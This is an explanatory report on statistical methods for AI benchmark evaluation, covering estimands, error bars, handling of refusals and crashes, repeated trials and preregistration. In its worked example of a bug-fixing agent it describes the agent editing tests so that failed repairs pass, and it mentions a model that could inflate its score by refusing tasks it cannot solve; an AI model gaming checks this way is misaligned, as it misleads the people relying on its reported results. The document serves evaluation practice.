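# Stating assumptions and measurement targets in statistical evaluations of AI capability

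## Benchmarks, scores and the statistical terms needed to read them

Much of the public evidence about what AI models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, government institutes and independent groups test models on them and publish the share each model got right. People use these scores to compare models, follow progress, and decide what to buy or release. But the scores have measurement error. The size of that error depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, which published results often don't make clear.

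Suppose a language model answers 140 of the 200 questions in a chemistry benchmark correctly, and its developer reports a score of 70%. An engineer checking whether last week's update damaged the model wants to know only how it does on these 200 questions. A company that plans to ask the model its own chemistry questions wants to know how it would do on similar ones, most of which nobody has written yet. A government worried about chemical weapons wants to know how good the model is at chemistry, which includes a lot that a quiz might never test.

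*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the engineer's quantity, performance on the fixed benchmark, "benchmark accuracy". It calls the company's quantity, performance on all potential items like those in the benchmark, "generalized accuracy". A score is less direct evidence of the ability itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, the social scientist's word for a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly, as height can. Researchers have to infer it, for instance from whether several mathematics benchmarks agree with one another. So the same 70% is close to a plain fact for the engineer but fairly weak evidence for the government. According to *New Report*,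 NIST's announcement of the report, evaluators often report one number without saying which accuracy they are trying to measure.

### How a benchmark run works

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is about the size of the invented chemistry test and simple enough to follow from start to finish. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with access to the web. Each question is called an item. One item gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart.

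A program sends each item to the model inside a prompt, a standing text with instructions for the task and the format of the answer. In the version documented on the *GPQA* page of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the model must reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Prompts vary between versions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four widely used implementations of GPQA-Diamond, only two of which include an instruction to think step by step before answering.

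The evaluator also has to choose settings. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word is, and its default ranges from 0 to 1 across the four implementations. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. For models with downloadable weights, the evaluator may also have to choose a provider, since several companies may serve the same model, and not always equally well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts these choices as part of the description of the evaluated system, along with the model's name and version. That seems right, because a score applies to a model in a particular configuration. For an agent, the configuration includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act in steps.

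Models do not always give the same answer twice, so many evaluators let the model try each item several times, and each attempt is called a trial. The AI company Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* documentation specifies five trials per item at a temperature of 0.6, for 990 answers in all. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government institutes.

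A short script can score a multiple-choice test by finding the letter in the model's reply and comparing it with the answer key. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a suite of tests. When a good answer can take many forms, evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade the replies against written criteria.

The headline score is usually the mean, which is the sum of the item scores divided by the number of items. When each item has several trials, the evaluator must first decide how to combine them. If a model gets an item right on two trials out of five, the same results give the item a score of 0.4 under averaging, 1 under a rule that gives credit if any trial succeeds, and 0 under a majority vote. As NAAIMES points out, the choice of rule affects what the evaluation measures, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret a score such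 as 70%.

### From a score to an interval

The estimand is the quantity an evaluator wants to estimate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives a real case where the choice of estimand matters. Two coding agents solved 396 (79.2%) and 394 (78.8%) of the 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems from real code repositories. If the estimand is success on those 500 tasks in those runs, the first agent certainly did better. If the estimand gives each repository equal weight, the evaluator has to recalculate the gap and check whether it is larger than the noise.

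Suppose the developer in the chemistry example wants to know the model's generalized accuracy, which is its expected score over all the questions of this kind that the benchmark could have included. "Expected" means the average over an endless run of attempts. Generalized accuracy is the estimand, and nobody can observe it directly. The estimator is the calculation that turns test results into a guess at the estimand, here 140 divided by 200. The estimate is the result, 70%.

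*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a benchmark's items were drawn at random from a superpopulation, an unseen and infinite stock of possible items. With a different draw of 200 items, the model might have got 134 right, or 147, with no change in its ability at chemistry. Over many such draws, the scores would scatter around the true value. The standard error is the typical size of that scatter, and it indicates how far off the developer's guess might be. The developer has only one set of 200 items, but can estimate the standard error from how much the scores vary from item to item. For 140 right out of 200, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points if the items are drawn independently.

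Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so the chemistry benchmark would need 800 to get down to 1.6 points. Small benchmarks are therefore imprecise for comparing good models. In the Artificial Analysis ranking for GPQA-Diamond, the top two entries, both settings of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, score 96.3% and 96.1%. That gap is smaller than the half a point that one of the benchmark's 198 items is worth.

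A confidence interval is a range built from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which for the chemistry score gives roughly 64% to 76%. The 95% describes the method. If many evaluators each drew their own 200 items and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the estimand. Strictly, this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the estimand lies between 64% and 76%, because any particular interval either contains it or does not. A published error bar may not show a 95% interval. Epoch AI's benchmarking site shows one standard error either side of the score, and a bar of that length would contain the estimand only about two times in three.

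The standard error depends on what the evaluator assumes would change if the test were repeated. Suppose the chemistry model gives exactly the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those 200 items is then 70% with no random error, and an engineer who cares only about those items can ignore the 3.2 points. The company with its own questions still has to account for them, because its uncertainty comes from the choice of items, and rerunning the same test doesn't reduce it.

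### Random error and systematic error

A standard error covers only random error. The JCGM, a joint committee of standards bodies, maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, which defines random error as the part that "varies in an unpredictable manner" when a measurement is repeated, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. NIST's measurement guidelines define random error as the difference between one result and the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements. More data brings an average closer to that mean but does not remove systematic error from it.

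In the chemistry test above, suppose the model really got 150 items right, but the scoring code rejected ten of those answers because they had a stray bracket around the letter. The score should have been 75%, not 70%. If the developer then built a benchmark of 20,000 items and the same code still wrongly rejected one answer in twenty, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points and the interval would narrow to between 69.4% and 70.6%. The result would look far more precise, but the interval would miss the correct score by more than four points.

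Random guessing on GPQA-Diamond should yield 25%, since every item has four options. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% over 16 runs, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. These models scored below 25% because they failed to put some answers in the required format, and the scoring rule gave those answers no credit. Averaging over 16 runs made the scores steadier but no more accurate as a measure of the models' knowledge.

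Faulty equipment has a similar effect. While setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work at a computer's command line, engineers at Anthropic noticed that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing infrastructure, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. When Epoch AI tested the same open models through different providers, some returned empty replies or cut answers off early, and each of these counted as wrong. Other systematic errors push scores up. A model may have seen the questions during training, which evaluators call contamination, or it may find the answers online during the test.

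With only a single result, it can be hard to tell the two kinds of error apart. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. With 198 items, those differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied over about the same range even when the set-up stayed the same. The prompt could well still have an effect of a few points, but the test is too small to show it.

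Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs gave a mean of 55% with a standard error of 3 points. Both scores are for the same benchmark, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings but cannot say which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. A gap this large may not be typical, since most of the developers' GPQA scores that Epoch checked closely matched its own measurements.

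An evaluator who finds a systematic error can correct it, for example by fixing the scoring code or rerunning the tasks that crashed. Errors nobody has found are harder to deal with, because repeating the test under the same conditions repeats them too.

### How error bars came to language model tests

These ideas are standard in most sciences. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, part of the agency's general guidance for laboratories, says that the result of a measurement "is complete only when accompanied by a quantitative statement of its uncertainty". Researchers working on language software were slow to adopt this practice. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports that a 2018 survey found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and that work in 2020 showed that many standard test sets were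 too small to detect the improvements papers claimed.

When Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote about evaluation statistics in November 2024, it was still customary to print the highest score in bold without reporting its uncertainty. Error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests. Miller named two exceptions. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between their answers, had popularized confidence intervals for its ratings, and Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models had included simple intervals on a number of tests. Miller argued that the Llama intervals were probably too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. Miller mainly urged researchers to treat evaluations as experiments, and the paper's practical advice included reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. Epoch AI has since adopted the paper's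 method for the error bars on its site.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that statistical testing was rare. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the articles dated from 2018 to 2024, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Official bodies took up the matter in 2026. On January 30 the US agency opened a draft set of practices for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering the whole process, from setting objectives to analyzing and reporting results. The report by Keller and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, followed in February. In July the international network behind the NAAIMES guide completed the guide as its first best-practice document,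 according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. In one line of a list of common problems with running tests, the guide calls for standard errors, confidence intervals or a similar measure with every result. It does not specify whether the interval should refer to the items in the benchmark or to the wider population of similar items.

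## Defining the quantity to be measured before the test is run

An evaluator can settle what an interval refers to before running any tasks. In medicine, two trials of the same drug can report different effects because one team counts patients who stopped taking it as failures and the other leaves them out. In 2019 an international council of drug regulators and companies agreed on guidance to prevent such confusion. The American edition is the Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the guidance, researchers start from the trial's objective, use it to define the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) precisely, and only then choose a method of calculation. They should not choose the estimand to suit the data they happen to have or a favorite method.

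Binette and Reiter (2024) adapted this approach to machine learning in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. They argue that evaluators too often stop after computing a benchmark score. Without a stated estimand, a margin of error does not refer to any defined quantity.

### The framework step by step

Suppose a software company is thinking of letting an AI agent repair security bugs in its code without supervision. It plans to test the agent on 200 bugs that its staff have already fixed. Each bug comes with tests that a correct repair must pass.

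The company first writes down the objective and the subject. The objective is the decision the result will inform, in this case whether to let the agent work alone. The subject is what is being tested, in this case the agent in one particular configuration.

The next step is to define the estimand, which has four parts. One is the population, meaning the cases the result should cover. The company might care about these 200 bugs, all 3,000 its staff fixed in the past two years, or the ones it will meet next year. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a paper on judging models from records of their use, shows how much this can matter. It defines two targets before introducing any method. One is how well a model would do on average if the whole population of users relied on it, and the other is how well it would do in a given context. A business choosing one model for everybody needs the average,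 while a service that picks a model for each request needs the figure for each context.

The definition also covers data handling, which includes how the evaluator obtains the tasks and answers and what happens when some are missing or wrong. Binette had earlier helped to evaluate a system that works out which patents belong to the same inventor. Annotators made the answer key by correcting the system's own output, so they tended to leave its less obvious mistakes alone. The score therefore measured how far the system's output was from a hand-corrected version of that output, rather than from the truth. Binette and Reiter think the team should have stated this distance as the estimand, instead of mentioning bias as a caveat. The distance was still useful to anyone trying to improve the system.

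The metric is what the evaluator records for each case, such as whether the repaired code passes its tests. Aggregation is the rule for combining those records into one number. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks ordinary accuracy down into three choices: use every item, score each one 0 or 1, and take the mean. An evaluator could make any of these choices differently.

Once the company has fixed the estimand, it picks an estimator. If it draws the 200 bugs at random from the 3,000, it can use the unweighted share of successful repairs. If it includes extra bugs of the most dangerous kind, it has to weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

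The last step is to choose a method for assessing the uncertainty, which may come from the small number of bugs, mistakes in the tests, or doubtful assumptions. For doubtful assumptions, the FDA guidance recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers keep the estimand the same, change an assumption, and check whether the result changes. They can also look for the tipping point, which is how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion.

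### Three evaluations that ranked the wrong model first

To show why the steps matter, Binette and Reiter built three simple demonstrations in which a common method puts models in the wrong order.

One experiment compared a linear regression with a small decision tree for predicting median house prices in 20,640 Californian census districts. Both models were trained on 2,000 districts drawn at random and compared by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the training data, training on the rest, measuring the error on the part held back, and repeating this until every part has been held back once. The tree was far better, with a typical error across the state of about $74,000, against $200,000 for the linear model. Yet in 50,000 repetitions, cross-validation picked the linear model 75.3% of the time.

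The trouble came from a few districts with extreme characteristics, for some of which the linear model predicted house prices in the negative millions. The metric was squared error averaged over all districts, which gives such large misses enormous weight. But a training sample could easily contain none of the extreme districts, and then cross-validation could not detect the problem. An estimator can be unbiased and still mislead most of the people who use it. Here, the mean cross-validation estimate of the linear model's squared error was 4.00, against a true value of 4.02, presumably because the few samples that did include extreme districts gave huge errors and pulled the average up.

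Somebody who only wants to price ordinary city homes may not care about those districts, so the linear model's worst predictions would be irrelevant to them. Writing down the population and the metric would have raised the question of whether those districts matter early on. Binette and Reiter suggest setting separate targets for city, suburban and rural districts, or drawing the sample so that it includes unusual ones.

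In another demonstration, two models grouped 400 photographs of 40 people by person. The measure was the F-score, which combines the share of the pairs a model grouped together that show the same person with the share of all true pairs that it found. On the full collection, model A scored 0.87 and model B scored 0.73. Labeling photographs is expensive, so evaluators often label only a sample. When Binette and Reiter simulated labeling only the photographs of ten randomly chosen people, model B averaged 0.90 and beat model A in 66% of 20,000 simulations.

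Here the sample was random, but including fewer people made the task easier. With 40 people, there are about 43 mismatched pairs of photographs for every true pair. With ten people, the ratio is only ten to one, so a model has fewer chances to confuse two faces. The evaluator wanted to know how the model performs on pairs from the full collection but tested it on pairs from a small one. If the evaluator instead defines the population as people, not pairs of photographs, and rewrites the F-score accordingly, a random sample of people is representative.

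The example closest to everyday AI testing compares two older open language models on a benchmark of formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. On these figures, Llama wins if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral wins otherwise. "Following formatting instructions" does not specify a mix, so whoever assembled the benchmark decided the ranking without meaning to. Binette and Reiter recommend that evaluators define the range of prompts explicitly, for example with templates, or report several narrow categories separately.

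### Refusals, crashes, timeouts and cheating

Some patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, add another one, or die. The FDA guidance calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that affect how to interpret a measurement or whether it exists. They differ from missing data, which are measurements the researchers wanted but failed to collect.

The distinction also applies well to AI. When an agent refuses a task, the evaluator has a complete record and only has to decide how to count the refusal. When the evaluator's own server fails halfway through a task, the result is missing, and the obvious remedy is to run the task again. A crash the agent causes, for example by filling the disk, is more like a refusal.

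The guidance describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Each one changes the question that the study answers.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a test of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: use the result regardless of the event | Record symptoms whether or not the patient took extra medication | Accept whatever the scoring program records, even if the agent cheated |
| Composite: make the event part of the outcome | Count stopping the drug because of side effects as a failure | Count a refusal, a timeout or cheating as a failure |
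| Hypothetical: ask what would have happened without the event | Estimate the symptoms if no extra medication had been available | Estimate the success rate if the agent had not refused |
| While on treatment: use results up to the event | Measure relief from symptoms for as long as the patient lives | Give credit for the steps an agent finished before time ran out |
| Principal stratum: study only cases where the event would not happen | Study patients who would be able to tolerate the drug | Study tasks that neither of two agents would refuse |

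An evaluator can use different strategies for different events. If a time limit is part of the job, a timeout is a failure. If the limit exists only to save the evaluator money, the hypothetical question of how the system would have done with more time is more interesting, and rerunning the unfinished tasks with a longer limit would answer it.

Hypothetical questions need careful wording. According to the guidance, "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the patient might have had no access to the medication or might not have needed it. "If the agent had not refused" is also ambiguous. The agent might have attempted the task because the evaluator reworded it or because the developer removed the agent's safety training, and its success rate could differ between the two cases.

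### Four scores from one set of runs

Suppose the company runs its test, with one attempt at each of the 200 bugs, and the scoring program records 140 as solved. The staff read the logs and find that the agent cheated on 6 of those 140 by editing the tests so that they would pass. Of the remaining 60 bugs, the agent refused to work on 10 because the request looked like hacking, the company's server crashed during 4, and 46 were ordinary failures.

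The logged score is 140 out of 200, or 70.0%, which estimates how often the agent gets the tests to pass by any means. If the company counts cheating as failure, the score is 134 out of 200, or 67.0%. This is the rate of genuine repairs when refusals and the company's server crashes also count as failures. If the company instead excludes the refusals and crashes while still counting cheating as failure, the score is 134 out of 186, or 72.0%. This is the rate of genuine repairs among the bugs that the agent agreed to work on and no crash interrupted.

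Dropping the cheating runs too gives 134 out of 180, or 74.4%, the success rate among runs with no refusal, crash or cheating. Few if any decisions seem to depend on this number. An agent may well cheat because it cannot find an honest solution, and in that case dropping the cheating runs only removes failures.

The gap between the lowest and highest scores is 7.4 points, more than twice the standard error for a test of this size. An error bar around any one of the four scores would not reflect its difference from the others, since all four come from the same runs.

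A bug that the agent refuses to fix is still in the company's software, so refusals should count as failures, as should cheating. The server crashes are not the agent's fault, and rerunning the four affected tasks would take little effort. Until someone reruns them, the company can say only that the agent repaired between 134 and 138 of the 200 bugs, or 67% to 69%.

A government agency worried about misuse might instead want to know how well the agent would do if it never refused, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The 72.0% is the correct answer only if the agent would repair the refused bugs at the same rate as the others. It refused the ten that looked most like hacking, and they could easily be harder or easier than the rest. Leaving the crashes aside, the agent might repair anywhere from 134 to 144 of the remaining 196 bugs, which is 68.4% to 73.5%.

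Running the same test more often would not narrow that range. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) give a short general proof of this in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, and refusals offer a simple example. Suppose two agents behave identically on the test and always refuse the same ten bugs, but one could repair all ten if it tried and the other could repair none. Any calculation based on the logs gives the same result for both agents, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, however much data there is. The evaluator needs different information, such as results from a version of the agent without the training that makes it refuse. Otherwise, the evaluator can state an assumption openly, change the target, or report the range.

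Dropping refusals can also spoil a comparison between models. A model that refused every task it could not solve would score 100%. The FDA guidance warns against a similar mistake in drug trials. Patients who stop taking one drug often differ from those who stop taking another, so comparing only the patients who continue mixes up the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. A trial patient usually gets only one of the treatments, but two AI agents can be given every task, so an evaluator can compare them on the tasks that neither refuses. The result would still apply only to tasks of that kind.

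Rules like these can change a published finding. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in models' answers to medical questions, registered a plan to exclude empty outputs. Its analysis instead gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4 on the omission scale. The hypothesis was only that each model's median would be above 0.5. Under the registered rules, five of the six models pass the test for that hypothesis, but GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08, where the plan required p < 0.05). The analysis also used individual responses instead of the planned averages over each scenario, so the empty outputs may not explain the whole difference. Readers can see the effect of these changes only because the paper lists its departures from the plan.

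### Combining repeated attempts

When an agent tries each task several times, the evaluator also has to decide which kind of success matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary agents with 60% accuracy. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The table shows how they would score under four rules with five attempts per task, assuming the attempts are independent.

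| Rule | Question it answers | Always solves the same 60% | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | How often does a single attempt succeed? | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | How often does at least one of five attempts succeed? | 60% | 99% |
| Majority vote | How often do at least three of five succeed? | 60% | 68% |
| Worst case, or pass^5 | How often do all five succeed? | 60% | 8% |

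If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all of them succeed is p^k. Pass@k can only rise as k grows, so a pass@k score means little unless the evaluator also reports k.

The right rule depends on how people will use the agent. A programmer with a reliable test suite can let the agent try five times and keep whichever attempt works, so pass@5 is a fair measure. Without a way to recognize a working attempt, pass@5 overstates what the user will get. Majority voting suits a system that produces several answers and submits the most common one. An airline whose agent handles the same refund request thousands of times cares about getting it right every time. Otherwise, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, customers in identical circumstances could get different decisions. The software company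 in the example gives each bug one attempt, so it wants the mean.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency directly. For each task they take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. They then average this over tasks. An agent that always solves the same tasks scores 1. In the long run the agent with a 60% chance on everything would score 0.04, but with only five runs per task it would average about 0.23, because five attempts often come out lopsided by chance. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a high score does not show that an agent is capable.

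The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while a combined reliability score improved only a little. That score covers consistency as well as factors such as sensitivity to rewording and whether an agent can predict its own failures. Two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold, are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general. The team set the temperature to zero wherever it could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

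An average is a poor target for measuring serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they urged the US standards agency to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes. But a few runs can miss the worst possible outcome. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring on each run, five runs will miss it about 95% of the time.

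### Committing to the plan in advance

These choices let an evaluator pick the most flattering number. A developer with the company's logs could publish 74.4%, mention the exclusions in a footnote, and say nothing untrue. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers record their hypotheses, measures, exclusions and method of analysis in a dated document that they cannot change without others noticing. This makes it harder to hide selective reporting and p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

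In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations. They note that developers have a strong incentive to make their systems look good, and can do so by omitting benchmarks on which a model did badly. The documents that large developers publish with new models contain little about why they chose certain benchmarks or whether they ran others. Drug companies had similar incentives, and most countries now require them to register their trials in advance.

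A plan is not much use unless it is specific. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, exact prompts, passing criteria and judging scripts before any data was generated. The researchers worried that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword later. Their software also checked the model's version after every call and stopped if the version had changed.

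The protection preregistration gives depends on the data not existing yet. In AI testing, unlike in drug trials, anyone can run a released model in private, find a set-up that gives the desired result, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering the study for a model that is not out yet. The researcher works out the procedure on current models, registers it with precise rules about which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model to be released.

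They tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of a set of peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the answer should have been none, and they counted a set-up as producing a hack if it labeled at least 3% as AI-written. Set-ups that produced a hack with one model failed to do so with the next in 73.9% of cases. For the second question, about calories in food diaries, the figure was 72.7%. They then preregistered their own experiment and ran it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced a hack with the previous model failed to do so with the new one. Because the threshold for a hack was low, some of the original hacks may have been flukes that would not have repeated anyway, but preregistration is partly meant to catch flukes.

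The idea suits studies that use a language model as a tool, for instance to classify documents. An evaluator who must test a particular model cannot wait for its successor. The closest equivalent is to choose the tasks, prompts and scoring rules using older models, then keep them unchanged when testing the new one.

A common objection is that nobody can fully specify exploratory testing in advance, because much AI testing is a search for behavior that nobody predicted, and no list of ways to cheat is likely to be complete. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about a neighboring field, adds that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive and that a registered plan does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing.

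The objection seems right about exploration, but it is weaker when applied to a headline score. The FDA guidance does not require an estimand for every exploratory objective, but it expects reports to label each analysis as planned in advance, added while the researchers did not know who got which treatment, or added afterwards. Researchers should also explain how their handling of any unforeseen event changes what they are estimating. Carro and colleagues similarly describe their plans as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and expect each round of testing to improve the plan for the next. So an evaluator who discovers a new form of cheating can write a rule for it, report the score with and without the rule, and apply it from the start next time.

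Researchers differ on how much a change of plan should weaken a study's claims. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze a timestamped plan and kept a dated ledger of every later change. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) used a much stricter plan, under which any recorded deviation would make every claim in the study "descriptive only". A deviation did occur, and the researchers applied the rule. This rule is hard to abuse, but it could tempt people to leave small deviations out of the record, so a dated ledger seems the better default for most evaluations.

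Few evaluators do any of this yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for documenting evaluations that includes a field for preregistration. According to the post *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, *Evaluation Cards* checked 635 benchmarks and found the field filled in for 0.0% of them. The post's author is developing a format for precommitment and so has an interest in this finding. An empty field also does not prove that no plan existed.

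### A specification to copy

The company in the example could have registered the following plan before running its test. Another evaluator can keep the left-hand column and replace the right-hand entries with their own.

| Part | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Objective | Decide whether to let the agent repair security bugs without supervision. Go ahead only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 60%. |
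| Subject | The exact model version, scaffold, prompt, tools and settings in the attached configuration file. |
| Population | The 3,000 security bugs that our staff fixed in the past two years. |
| Data | 200 of those bugs, drawn at random. Two engineers check the tests for each bug before the run, and nobody changes them afterwards. |
| Metric | 1 if the repair passes the original tests without cheating, otherwise 0. |
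| Refusals | Failure, because the bug remains. Report how many. |
| Cheating | Failure. This includes editing the tests, looking up the known repair, and writing code that only works for the test cases. Two reviewers read the log of every passing run. |
| Timeouts | Failure after two hours, the longest we would wait in practice. |
| Crashes | Failure if the agent caused the crash. If our server caused it, rerun the task up to twice with the same settings, then treat the result as missing. |
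| Aggregation | One attempt per bug. Every bug has equal weight in the mean. |
| Estimator | Successful repairs divided by the number of bugs with a result. |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval that treats the bugs as a random sample from the population. |
| Sensitivity analysis | Recalculate with all missing results as failures, then with all of them as successes. Also report the score as logged. |
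| Serious harm | List every attempt that damaged working code, with its severity. Do not average this into the score. |
| Changes to the plan | Date and explain each one. Report the main result under the original rules as well, and label any new analysis as exploratory. |

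## Performance on a fixed test and performance on similar questions

The population an evaluator specifies in such a plan affects how wide the confidence interval has to be. In the chemistry example, the engineer and the company both start from 70% but need different error bars.

In the NIST report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues call the engineer's target "benchmark accuracy" and the company's target "generalized accuracy." This account of the report is based on its abstract and NIST's announcement.

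A model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so it has some chance of getting each question right. Benchmark accuracy is the average of those chances over the 200 questions, and generalized accuracy is their average over the superpopulation. Both can therefore differ from the 70% that the developer saw.

### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose the chemistry model always gets 104 of the items right, always gets 24 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 72 right. Its expected score is (104 + 36) / 200, or 70%. On a real benchmark, the chance of a right answer would take many more values across items, but the arithmetic would be the same.

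Within-item variance, W, measures how much the model's results vary across repeated attempts at the same item. If the model has probability p of success on an item, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). This variance is 0 for the 128 predictable items and 0.25 for the other 72, so the average over all 200 is 0.09.

Between-item variance, B, measures how much the chance of a right answer differs from item to item. The chances for the 104, 24 and 72 items lie 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 away from the mean of 0.70, and averaging the squared distances over all 200 items gives B = 0.12. B and W add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to a randomly chosen item (0.7 × 0.3).

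Now let the model try each of n items K times. If the engineer repeats the test, the items stay the same, so only W matters. Averaging K independent trials divides an item's variance by K, and averaging over n items divides it by n again. The standard error for the fixed test is therefore

√(W / (nK)).

The company has to imagine a different set of n items as well. A new set might contain 30 of the hopeless items instead of 24, and the score would fall even if the model had no bad luck on any of them. This adds B/n to the variance, so the standard error for the population is

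√((B + W/K) / n).

Miller splits the variance in the same way, and *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) proves an equivalent formula. The table shows the 95% margin for the chemistry test, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Trials per item | Margin for these 200 items | Margin for similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
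| 5 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.8 |

With enough trials, the engineer can measure benchmark accuracy to any desired precision. But the company's margin cannot fall below about 4.8 points without more items, because the B/n term does not depend on K. If the developer collected one answer to each of 1,000 different items instead of five answers to each of 200, the company's margin would be 2.8 points instead of 5.1.

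Both formulas assume that trials on the same item are independent. The second also assumes that the items are independent, which fails when several questions are about the same passage.

### What repeated trials are worth

Repeating trials helps more when W is larger relative to B. Running unlimited trials per item instead of one would divide the variance for the population by 1 + W/B. For the chemistry test this factor is 1.75, so repetition can shrink the margin by at most 24%.

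Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this ceiling in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. For the median model the factor was 1.34, so even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%. The largest possible reduction for any model was 23%. On average, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average away.

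That study used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and repeated trials could reduce the variance by more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. Miller works through a case in which the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case W is twice B, so unlimited trials would cut the variance by two-thirds.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that within-item noise is usually the larger part of the total noise. Wang measures the difference between two models on the same items, mostly at higher temperatures. Taking the difference cancels much of the items' shared difficulty, so repeating each item can be worthwhile in a comparison even when it does little for a single score.

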